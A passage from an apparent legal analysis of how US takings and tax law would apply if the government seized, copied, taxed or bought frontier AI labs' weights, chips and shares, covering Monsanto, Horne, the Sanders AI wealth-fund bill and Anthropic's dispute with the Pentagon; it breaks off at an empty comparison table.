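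The labs' argument is good but untested. No modern Supreme Court decision requires the government to pay simply because it bans an activity and then carries it on itself. The argument would most likely fall under the third *Penn Central* factor, the character of the government's action. There it could lead a court to require compensation for a 70 percent loss, which would not normally be enough. A court would want evidence that Congress wanted the labs' resources as well as public safety. The most useful evidence would be the project's budget, if it showed that the government was counting on hiring the labs' researchers and buying their chips at distressed prices.

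## Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto and the taking of a lab's weights and secrets

A ban on training lets a lab keep everything it has already built. The government would want some of that for a federal project, above all the model weights, and could copy them. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticide safety tests, is the main precedent on what the government owes for copying a secret.

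### A promise that lasted six years

Monsanto, a chemical company based in Missouri, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides. It had to submit the studies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a product for sale. A competitor with a similar product could save years of work if the EPA relied on Monsanto's studies when considering the competitor's application.

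In 1978 Congress let the EPA use one company's pesticide data to evaluate another company's application. The company that submitted the data got ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. For most other data, a later applicant only had to offer payment during the first 15 years, and arbitrators would set the amount if the companies could not agree. The EPA could also disclose most safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked the program.

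All eight justices who took part agreed that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that property rights come from sources such as state law, and Missouri recognized trade secrets as property. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and it passes to the bankruptcy trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The EPA argued that the federal program overrode Missouri's law. Blackmun answered that the Takings Clause would then have "lost all vitality", since Congress could cancel any property right by passing a statute.

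Whether the EPA had taken anything depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing such data or using them for a competitor without consent. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, so breaking it could be a taking. After 1978 the law specified what the EPA would do with companies' data, and any company that still applied had accepted those terms. Before 1972 the pesticide law did not address the use or disclosure of data. Blackmun held that without an express promise, a company in a heavily regulated industry could not count on secrecy.

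Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, already forbade officials to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. She saw no reason why a promise should count only if Congress put it in the pesticide statute. Her view lost, so a lab that lets officials examine its models under the voluntary process of June 2026 would be wise to get an explicit promise about who may use any weights it hands over, and for what.

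Monsanto could not stop the program, even for data from the six protected years. The Court held that a judge may not block a taking for public use that Congress has authorized if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. The taking counted as public use even though rival companies would benefit most, because Congress believed that sharing the data would increase competition. The government could cite that part of the decision if a federal AI project gave one lab's secrets to engineers from another.

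### Why labs depend on secrecy

Secrets make up much more of a frontier lab's value than test data did of Monsanto's, partly because copyright probably does not cover the lab's weights and patents are hard to get. A patent requires a specific invention, and Musser notes that a new algorithm or model architecture may be too abstract to qualify. He adds that much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, none of which looks much like an invention.

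Unlike a patent or copyright, a trade secret is lost once it is published. If a lab's weights became public, the lab would still have its chips and staff, but anyone with enough hardware could run its best product. A developer that has already released its weights therefore has no trade secret left in them for the government to take.

Distillation from a model's answers weakens the labs' position somewhat, because trade secret law generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. Government lawyers could therefore argue for lower compensation. They could hardly argue that weights are worthless as secrets, because labs spend heavily on guarding them.

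### Cigarette recipes and Grok's training data

Monsanto had given its data to the EPA voluntarily. Labs facing a compelled handover would more closely resemble the tobacco companies in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required them to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let the state publish the list if this "could reduce risks to public health". Only a few people at each company knew a full recipe, and suppliers shipped ingredients in packages that disguised the contents. Competitors had tried and failed to copy one another's cigarettes using chemical analysis.

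Judge Juan Torruella concluded that the law was a taking. The companies had submitted nothing yet, so they did not need a promise of secrecy from the agency and could rely on the state's general protection of trade secrets. Publication would destroy those secrets completely, while the health benefit was speculative. Texas already collected similar lists in confidence. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but would have gone further, reading *Monsanto* to mean that once an owner reasonably expects secrecy, any government use or disclosure is a taking. The third judge dissented, so the decision offers no single rule. As Holland & Knight (2004) points out, the companies won an injunction, not money. Massachusetts had provided no way to pay them, and the Tucker Act, under which Monsanto had to seek compensation afterward, covers only claims against the United States.

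Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was the first AI lab to try this argument and has had less success. It sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as sources, size and collection dates. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries.

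On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI had not identified a specific secret that the summary would reveal. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires that a win be likely.

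xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The company says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions.

The Ninth Circuit has recently taken a narrow view of takings claims over trade secrets. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it rejected a drug industry challenge to an Oregon law that lets the state publish companies' trade secrets when it finds this in the public interest. The industry association complained in its Supreme Court petition, PhRMA (2026), that under this reasoning drug makers could never bring a takings claim over their secrets. AI has no comparable history of regulation, but Hattingh (2026),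 in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that this weakens the labs' position because a company in such a new field could not reasonably assume that disclosure rules would never come.

Claims for compensation from a federal project go to a different set of courts, so neither the tobacco case nor the drug case would bind the judges who decide them. A lab ordered to deliver its weights could easily name the secret, so it would also avoid xAI's main difficulty.

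### Chips and raisins

Chips are the easiest asset to analyze because of a precedent involving raisins. Under a New Deal program to support prices, raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, which could sell it or give it away. In 2002–03 the share was 47 percent. Marvin and Laura Horne, growers in California, refused to comply and turned away the government's trucks. Officials fined them about $480,000, the market value of the raisins, and added a penalty of more than $200,000.

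In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight justices agreed that the federal raisin reserve program took the growers' property. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government has the same duty to pay when it takes your car as when it takes your home. Because this was a physical seizure, the Court did not weigh the three *Penn Central* factors. The growers' right to a share of any profit from the reserved raisins did not change the result.

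Roberts accepted that the government could have limited raisin sales without automatically having to pay the growers, even if they lost the same income. But the Constitution, he wrote, "is concerned with means as well as ends." The gold mine owners lost because of the same distinction. The government may therefore owe a lab nothing for ordering it to switch off its chips, but it must pay for them if it seizes them.

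Many labs rent much of their computing power. If the government took rented machines, it would pay the cloud company for them, and the lab could claim the value of its remaining lease. If the government used the machines for a year and then returned them, it would owe market rent.

### A second copy of the weights

Suppose federal engineers copy a lab's weights onto their own drives. The government would say that nothing is missing, because the lab still has the file and can keep serving customers.

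The lab has a good answer in *Monsanto*. Blackmun wrote that the right to exclude others is central to the definition of a trade secret, and that an owner loses the property once others are allowed to use it. Monsanto could still use its own studies to develop products, but he considered this irrelevant. The Court applied a similar idea to land in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Six justices held that the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out, even though the growers kept their land and crops.

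Copying a file is less certain to count as a physical taking, which automatically requires payment. In its 1984 *Reply Brief for the Appellant*, the Justice Department called comparisons with invasions of tangible property "overdrawn". Blackmun used the multi-factor test, and Torruella noted in the tobacco case that the Supreme Court had never said whether anyone can physically take a secret. Hattingh knows of no owner who has won on the theory that someone can. He adds that the theory fits public disclosure awkwardly because publication destroys a secret without transferring it to anyone. A handover does transfer the secret, so a lab would have a better case than xAI. *Horne* also helps the lab, because Roberts quoted an old statement that the government cannot use a patented invention without paying, any more than it can use private land.

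Compensation depends on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and the government's best argument is that the lab's loss would be small. Blackmun said in a footnote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If the Pentagon kept its copy on classified servers and used it only for military planning, no commercial rival would gain anything.

Suppose the government copies the weights of a lab that could sell exclusive control of them for $40 billion (the figures here are invented). If the copy stays inside the Pentagon, the lab mainly loses the fees the Pentagon would have paid for access, perhaps $3 billion. If the federal project uses the copy to offer the public the same model at cost, most of the lab's customers may leave, and it might lose $30 billion. If the law also bars the lab from running its own copy, the government has in effect taken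 the whole asset and should owe close to $40 billion.

In the same footnote, Blackmun wrote that a company cannot recover profits it loses because disclosure reveals harmful side effects of its product. By that reasoning, if customers left a lab after federal testers reported that its model could help people make weapons, the lab could not recover the lost sales, because it would not have lost a competitive secret.

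If foreign spies stole the weights from a federal server and published them, the lab could be harmed more than it was by the government's copying. Courts generally do not treat official carelessness as a taking, because the government must have intended the loss or done something that would naturally lead to it. A lab negotiating over a handover statute would therefore want it to cover leaks explicitly.

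### Code, patents and data

Training code has more legal protection than weights because copyright covers code written by people. The Copyright Office's position is that AI outputs cannot be copyrighted, so code that a lab's own models produced has less protection. Copyright covers only the code as written, so a federal team could read it, learn the method and write its own version. The lab would then have to rely on trade secret law to protect the method.

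The statute 28 U.S.C. 1498 governs federal use of patents and copyrights. If the government uses a patented invention without a license, the owner can sue it for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The statute also protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent, so if one lab ran the federal project and used a rival's patented training technique, the rival could sue only the United States. The rules for copyright are similar.

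Congress did not include trade secrets in section 1498, so an owner of secrets has to rely on the Constitution. As Musser recounts, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim over government infringement, so their right to payment depends on section 1498, which Congress could amend.

Data are the most complicated asset because much of what a lab holds belongs to others. A lab doesn't own the public web pages it has collected, but *Monsanto* used a definition of trade secrets that includes a "compilation of information", so the selection and cleaning of those pages could be property. News archives and books that the lab licensed still belong to their publishers, who could bring their own claims under section 1498 if federal engineers copied the works. Conversations with users raise privacy questions that paying the lab would not settle.

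### Disclosure as the price of a license

The government might avoid paying compensation by requiring a license to train or sell a frontier model and giving licenses only to labs that deposit their weights with a federal agency. After 1978, Monsanto had to let the EPA use its data if it wanted to sell pesticides. The Court called this a voluntary exchange and required only that the condition be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Musser suggests that drafters of AI rules could use this part of the decision by not promising secrecy.

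The labs would reply with the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit that has little connection to that right. The Massachusetts law was also optional in a sense, since tobacco companies could have stopped selling there. Torruella answered that selling a lawful product is closer to an ordinary right, like building on your own land, than to a special benefit. Pesticide companies had at least received a license and a period of exclusive use in return for their data.

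In *Horne* the government argued that the Hornes could have avoided the program by planting different crops or selling their grapes for wine. Roberts rejected this too, and distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Congress would say that frontier models are closer to pesticides. The labs would struggle to prove otherwise, because they have discussed the dangers so openly.

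Much would then depend on what the agency did with the weights. Under *Cedar Point*, the government can generally require reasonable safety inspections in return for a license. Testing the weights and keeping them secure would fit that description. Giving them to a federal project to build a competing model would be much harder to justify, because that would not make the lab's own model safer. The EPA did use Monsanto's data to help competitors, but those data were safety studies, and reusing them saved other companies from repeating the tests.

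A condition also works poorly on models that already exist. Hattingh makes this point about AB 2013, which covers models released since 2022. Their developers can no longer decide to stay out of the market. Under a full monopoly, private labs could not get a license, so the government would have nothing to offer in exchange for their weights and methods. It could use a license condition to collect them only in the years before it closed the market.

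### Waiting for the money

Large claims under the Tucker Act go to the Court of Federal Claims, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The owner has six years to sue. While the case continues, the federal project can keep using the weights.

Owners can wait years for compensation. Pewee Coal lost control of its mine in 1943 and got its final judgment in 1951. Hughes Aircraft sued under section 1498 in 1973 over satellites that used its patented method of controlling their orientation, and the last appeal ended in 1999. Owners are entitled to interest when payment for a taking is delayed, but a young lab might run out of money before it collected any. Experts would also have to value weights that nobody had ever sold, as of the day the government copied them, and the model would be obsolete by the time they testified.

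A lab could seek an injunction, instead of waiting to sue for compensation after the taking, in two situations. First, *Monsanto* bars an injunction only if the taking is "duly authorized by law", so if a president ordered the handover without a statute, the labs could ask a judge to stop it, as the steel companies did in 1952. Second, Congress could inadvertently allow an injunction if its statute cut off suits under the Tucker Act without providing another way to get full compensation.

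In Horne v. Department of Agriculture, the Hornes refused to deliver raisins the government demanded and raised the Takings Clause as a defense when it fined them. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed the defense because the farm statute had its own procedure for contesting penalties, which replaced a Tucker Act suit. Two years later the Court canceled the fine, and the Hornes never had to hand over the raisins. A lab could try the same defense if an AI statute enforced its handover order with fines, though a careful drafter would send every dispute about payment to the Court of Federal Claims.

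## The Sanders plan and the price of taking over AI companies

A government that owned the frontier labs would control their chips and weights, so it would not have to seize the chips or copy the weights. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public acquire half of every large AI company without paying for it.

### A tax paid in new shares

Sanders previewed the plan on June 1 and introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on June 18. He reasons that AI models learned from books, songs, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced, so the public should share in the wealth. The bill's findings call AI "a public resource" and accuse "a small number of oligarchs" of essentially stealing the work behind it. Sanders also wants control, arguing in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from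 his office, that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained above a computing threshold. The company would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and hand them over. An investor's ten shares would then represent 5 percent of the company instead of 10. The bill would override any limit in the company's charter, and the tax would apply again whenever the company issued more shares, even to its employees. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent.

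A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put directors on each company's board. Those directors could pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when this hurt the company's finances. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for cause. The Supreme Court has become hostile to such limits on removal, and without this one, a president could fire commissioners over how they voted the shares.

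The bill would not create a federal monopoly, because the companies would remain separate, new ones could enter the market, and the commission could not coordinate competitors. But if Congress can take half of a company this way, it is hard to see why it could not take all of it. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law in court. The bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

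### Taxing half a company

The law professor Ilya Somin argued that the plan was unconstitutional in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy before Sanders had released a bill. He argued that stock is private property, and that even scholars who disagree about most of takings law agree that the government must pay when it confiscates property outright. Taking only half of the stock would not remove the duty to pay, because the Supreme Court has required compensation even when a state made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box.

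Somin thinks calling the plan a tax changes nothing, especially since control is one of its main purposes. If the label were enough, Congress could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. He also rejects Sanders's justification, because almost everything people make depends on knowledge that others produced earlier. Writers whose work the labs used illegally can sue for damages, and giving shares to the Treasury would not compensate them.

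Investors lose as much when the bill's new shares dilute their stake as they would by giving up half of their existing shares, so issuing new shares does not really answer Somin's objection. But it could affect who may sue. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80 percent of the company. A large shareholder sued over the dilution, and in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to bring it. A lab would therefore be wise to sue before government directors joined its board.

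The best defense of the plan starts from the fact that every tax takes property without compensation. In 2013 the Supreme Court said it was beyond dispute that taxes are not takings. High rates do not normally change that. The Court has upheld the federal estate and gift taxes, which apply to transfers of wealth, and the top estate tax rate was 77 percent from 1941 to 1976. In 1916 the Court left room for an exception if a supposed tax is so arbitrary that it is really confiscation, but judges have hardly ever applied it.

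Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose work inspired the bill, add in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a tax need not be paid in cash. Bearer-Friend's earlier article *Tax Without Cash* describes a taxpayer who gave the Internal Revenue Service a used flatbed truck. The two professors' main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland's oyster beds were running out, and young oysters need old shells to grow on, so the state required packing companies to hand over 10 percent of their empty shells. One company called this a taking. The Court answered that Maryland could have demanded the same value in money, and that paying in shells made little difference to the company.

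That case supports the Sanders bill less than it first seems to. Maryland asked for a tenth of a cheap by-product and could accept cash instead, while the bill would take half of a company and offers no cash alternative. In the 2015 raisin case, Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the shells from raisins because wild oysters belonged to the state before anyone harvested them. Sanders's finding that AI is a public resource would make the labs' position more like that of the oyster packers. But Maryland's ownership of its oysters was already established, and in *Monsanto* the Court refused to let Congress cancel a property right by statute.

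Unlike oyster shells, shares also carry voting rights. A judge could strike down the bill without deciding whether it was a taking, by relying on the view in *NFIB* that the taxing power only lets Congress make people pay money. The government could then try to defend the transfer under the Commerce Clause, but it would have given up its best answer to the takings claim.

As written, the bill would probably fail. A smaller tax that companies could pay in cash or shares would have a much better chance. But the richest companies could keep government directors off their boards by paying cash, which would defeat one of Sanders's aims.

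### Owning stock or doing business

Even a genuine tax must follow the Constitution's rules for its type. Congress has to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. Wiki Law School's *Constitution of the United States/Art. I/Sec. 9/Clause 4 Direct Taxes* gives the example of a state with one-twentieth of the population, whose residents would owe one-twentieth of the total.

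Apportioning a tax on AI companies by state population would be absurd. If Congress wanted to raise $1 trillion, Vermont would owe about $2 billion because it has about 0.2 percent of the population, even though no major lab is based there. California, where most of the labs are, would owe only about 12 percent. The Sanders tax is therefore effectively unworkable if it is a direct tax.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its most recent guidance in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore owned part of a foreign company that had reinvested its earnings, and the government taxed them $14,729 on their share. They argued that this was an unapportioned direct tax on their stock. The Court ruled against them because the company had earned income that Congress could attribute to its owners, and said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax holdings or wealth. Justice Kavanaugh's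 opinion offered a rough test, quoted in the Independence Institute's *Clearing Up the Confusion About the Constitution’s Term “Direct Taxes”* (2025): direct taxes fall on "persons or property", and indirect taxes fall on "activities and transactions".

By that test, a yearly tax on everyone who owns AI stock would probably be direct. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *More on Moore* also cites a passage in *NFIB* that treats taxes on personal property as direct. This is a serious problem for wealth taxes generally, but the Sanders bill taxes companies for being in the AI business, not people for owning stock. It calls the charge an excise, a kind of indirect tax.

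The government has good precedents for that description. In 1911 the Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, even though Congress based the amount on the corporation's income. A few years later Congress taxed companies according to the fair value of their stock, and the Court treated that as an excise too. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* argues that courts have long interpreted "excise" broadly and "direct tax" narrowly when a tax could be either. *Sharing the Algorithm*, the 2025 academic proposal behind the bill, notes that an excise would also reach labs that lose money and so owe no income tax.

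But the same article distinguishes its proposed AI tax from excises, partly because an ordinary excise gives the public no say in how a company is run. Opponents will quote that and point out that the amount doesn't depend on how much AI business a company does. A robotics maker with $201 million in sales would give up half of its stock, and so would a lab with sales of $50 billion. The additional tax on later share issues is easier to defend as an excise, since issuing stock is a transaction. The government probably has the better argument on apportionment, but that argument would not answer Somin's objection.

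### What changes if the government pays

Paying for the companies would remove most of these problems. The Fifth Amendment's "public use" requirement would be easy to meet, because the Court interpreted it very broadly in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). The Connecticut city wanted to replace a neighborhood with offices, a hotel and new housing, but Susette Kelo and several neighbors refused to sell. The Court ruled 5–4 that the city could take their homes because the city had a serious plan to create jobs and tax revenue, even though private developers would use the land.

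Justice Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, warned that courts should still reject a taking meant to favor a particular private party. A lab could use his opinion if the government took its assets and handed them to a rival for no convincing reason, but the opinion would be little help against a federal project. Even Justice Thomas, who wanted a much stricter rule, would have allowed takings in which the government itself owns and uses the property.

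With a clear statute and full payment, Congress could probably buy the labs whether or not they wanted to sell. The main obstacle to the purchase would be the price. Congress would also have to act within its enumerated powers and respect the First Amendment in running the labs, and buying them would not stop anyone from starting a new one.

### Two labs for $2 trillion

The government would normally have to pay the labs' fair market value. In June 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public, the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* predicted a market value above $1 trillion for each. At $1 trillion each, buying both would cost $2 trillion. The table compares several possible purchases with the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in fiscal 2025. The second row adds an assumed 30 percent premium for full control, which corporate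 buyers often pay.

| What the government would get | Value in mid-2026 | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2 trillion | 29 percent |
| The same two labs, with a 30 percent premium | $2.6 trillion | 37 percent |
| Half of the seven largest AI companies, by the Washington Examiner's estimate | $2.5 trillion | 36 percent |
| Half of every company the Sanders bill covers, by his office's estimate | $7 trillion | 100 percent |

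The last figure is so large because the bill also covers companies that make AI chips or run data centers. A federal monopoly would not need all of those companies, but it would need more than two labs. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no share price of its own, so a court would have to estimate its value.

Congress could borrow the $2 trillion, which would add about 5 percent to a federal debt that The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) puts at $39 trillion. At a 4 percent rate, interest would be $80 billion a year. That equals 40 percent of the $200 billion federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders cite, but a government that believed national survival was at stake could afford it.

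Running the labs would add to that cost. The Congressional Research Service puts AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion for 2026. Much of that is for data centers that serve ordinary customers. A government project might not need all of them, but it would have to fund some of this investment itself or keep selling to the public.

The estimate could also soon be outdated. By August, Schneier and Sanders had described a slump in Nvidia's stock and a sharp fall in SpaceX's shares soon after its public offering. If both labs lost half their value, the figure in the first row would fall to $1 trillion.

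### When the buyer moves the price

The government would itself influence those valuations. Courts try to exclude the purchase's effect from the price, using rules they developed mostly for land. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land for a railroad line that a dam project had displaced. The Court held that owners whose land was likely to be part of the project from the start could not collect the increase in value that the project had caused. In 1949, it held that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned during the Second World War could not collect the extra value created by the government's own urgent demand for tugs.

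The rule also protects owners. In 1961 the Court said that judges must ignore a fall in value caused by the expectation that the government will take the property.

Suppose a lab is worth $800 billion before anyone expects a takeover (the figures are invented). If Congress begins debating a federal project and the value rises to $1 trillion because investors hope for a generous buyout, the government should still owe $800 billion. It should owe the same amount if investors instead fear confiscation and the value falls to $500 billion.

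The effect of regulation on the price is harder to determine. If Congress passes a real safety law for the whole industry and the lab's value falls to $600 billion, the government can argue that any buyer would pay only $600 billion because any buyer would have to obey the law. Courts have accepted wartime price controls as a measure of compensation on similar reasoning. The lab would answer that Congress passed the safety law to make the takeover cheaper. That argument would be strongest if the same statute banned private training and authorized the purchase, and much weaker if Congress passed the ban several years before it authorized the purchase.

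Federal contracts raise a similar question. A lab that already earns money from the Pentagon could reasonably count those earnings toward its value, because another private owner could expect to keep them. It could not count any extra amount the government might pay because of its own strong desire to control the model. In practice these effects would be very hard to separate, since an AI company's share price also responds to new models, interest rates and competitors' actions, and expert witnesses would disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars.

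### The government's 40 stakes

The government has also been acquiring stakes in companies by agreement. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, becoming its largest shareholder. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing. By November 2026 the government held stakes in 40 companies. Some of these companies had limited choice, because the administration had withheld most CHIPS Act funds and restructured some of the deals to include federal ownership, according to Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*.

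The legal basis for these stakes is often unclear. For Intel, the government's best argument is that the CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department enter into "other transactions" as well as make grants and loans. Critics can answer that Congress provided the money to get factories built, and that a general phrase should not turn a subsidy program into an investment fund. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has bought stakes in mining and defense companies without ever stating a legal basis, and finds the likely justifications unconvincing. These deals are hard to challenge in court because both parties agreed to them and few outsiders can show harm.

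The federal government may take stakes in AI labs next. President Trump said on June 5 that his administration would "look into" a stake in AI companies, which he called a partnership with the public, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake, which would be worth $50 billion at a $1 trillion valuation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other companies do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

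A donated stake has legal advantages. The president would not need money from Congress to buy it, and a company that freely gives away shares has no takings claim. Congress would still have to decide where the shares go if the public is to receive dividends. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that a president cannot create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order.

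Such a gift may not be freely given. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, argue that a company cannot bargain normally with a government that controls its federal contracts, antitrust exposure and data center permits. From the left, Bearer-Friend and Polcz go further and call voluntary deals a form of corruption in which companies give up shares to hold off regulation. They also expect these shares to carry no voting rights and warn that a later administration could cancel them.

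If officials threatened to block a lab's next model unless it handed over shares, the lab could argue that the demand was an unconstitutional condition on approval. It would need evidence of the threat and would have to be willing to fight its regulator in court. Anthropic's response to the June export order suggests that a lab with a product to sell may prefer to settle.

A 5 percent stake would not give the government control of OpenAI or the power to stop other companies from training models, but it could make a closed market more likely. As Axios notes in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a government that owns part of these companies gains financially when they grow. If it also licensed frontier training, it would have a reason to refuse licenses to newcomers that might take business from the labs it partly owned.

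### Waiting for the labs to fail

Schneier and Sanders argue that the government should wait before taking over AI companies. Models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, they say, and competitors give similar ones away, so investors may eventually decide that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money. If the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over without a "golden parachute" for investors or executives, and to bring researchers' pay closer to civil service levels.

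A failing AI company would cost the government less to take over because compensation depends on market value. In the AIG case, a trial judge found in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand the company's stock, but awarded the shareholders nothing. He reasoned that without the rescue, AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless. The appeals court later threw out the ruling on authority, so the case is weak support for seizing a company in trouble, though the judge's reasoning about price is still persuasive.

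Taking over a bankrupt lab would still cost money. Lenders who had accepted its chips as security would have a claim to them, and those chips might still sell for billions. Congress faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when Penn Central and other northeastern railroads went bankrupt. It created a company called Conrail to take over much of their track and equipment. The Supreme Court allowed the transfer in 1974 because the owners could sue for any shortfall in compensation. Penn Central's estate eventually settled for about $2.1 billion, although its trains had been losing money for years.

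The simplest approach would be for the government to buy the labs' assets at a bankruptcy sale as an ordinary bidder, which would involve no taking. It could not safely force a lab into bankruptcy by banning its sales, because the owners would then demand what the lab was worth before the ban.

A low price could also be a bad bargain if researchers left. Schneier and Sanders accept that those unhappy with government pay would leave, and any surviving private labs could hire them. A monopoly would leave no such labs in the United States, but researchers could still go abroad or quit the field.

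## Anthropic v. Department of War and forcing an unwilling lab to serve

If the government bought a lab, it would get the lab's property, but not the cooperation of people who object to its plans. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for two purposes, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon broke the law.

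### "All lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail how the relationship broke down.

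Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could choose and attack a target by itself. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He made similar arguments in a public essay in January 2026. That month Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

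The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how he could justify both threats, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

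Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, so no court had to decide whether Hegseth could require the company to keep serving.

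On March 2, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic received formal notice that same day.

### One dispute in two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing. Section 3252 of the military code lets him exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agency heads exclude risky information technology more generally. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

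In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on March 26. The appeals court refused to suspend the other designation on April 8. According to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. Lin made her order permanent after ruling on August 27. Judge Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on September 25.

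| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
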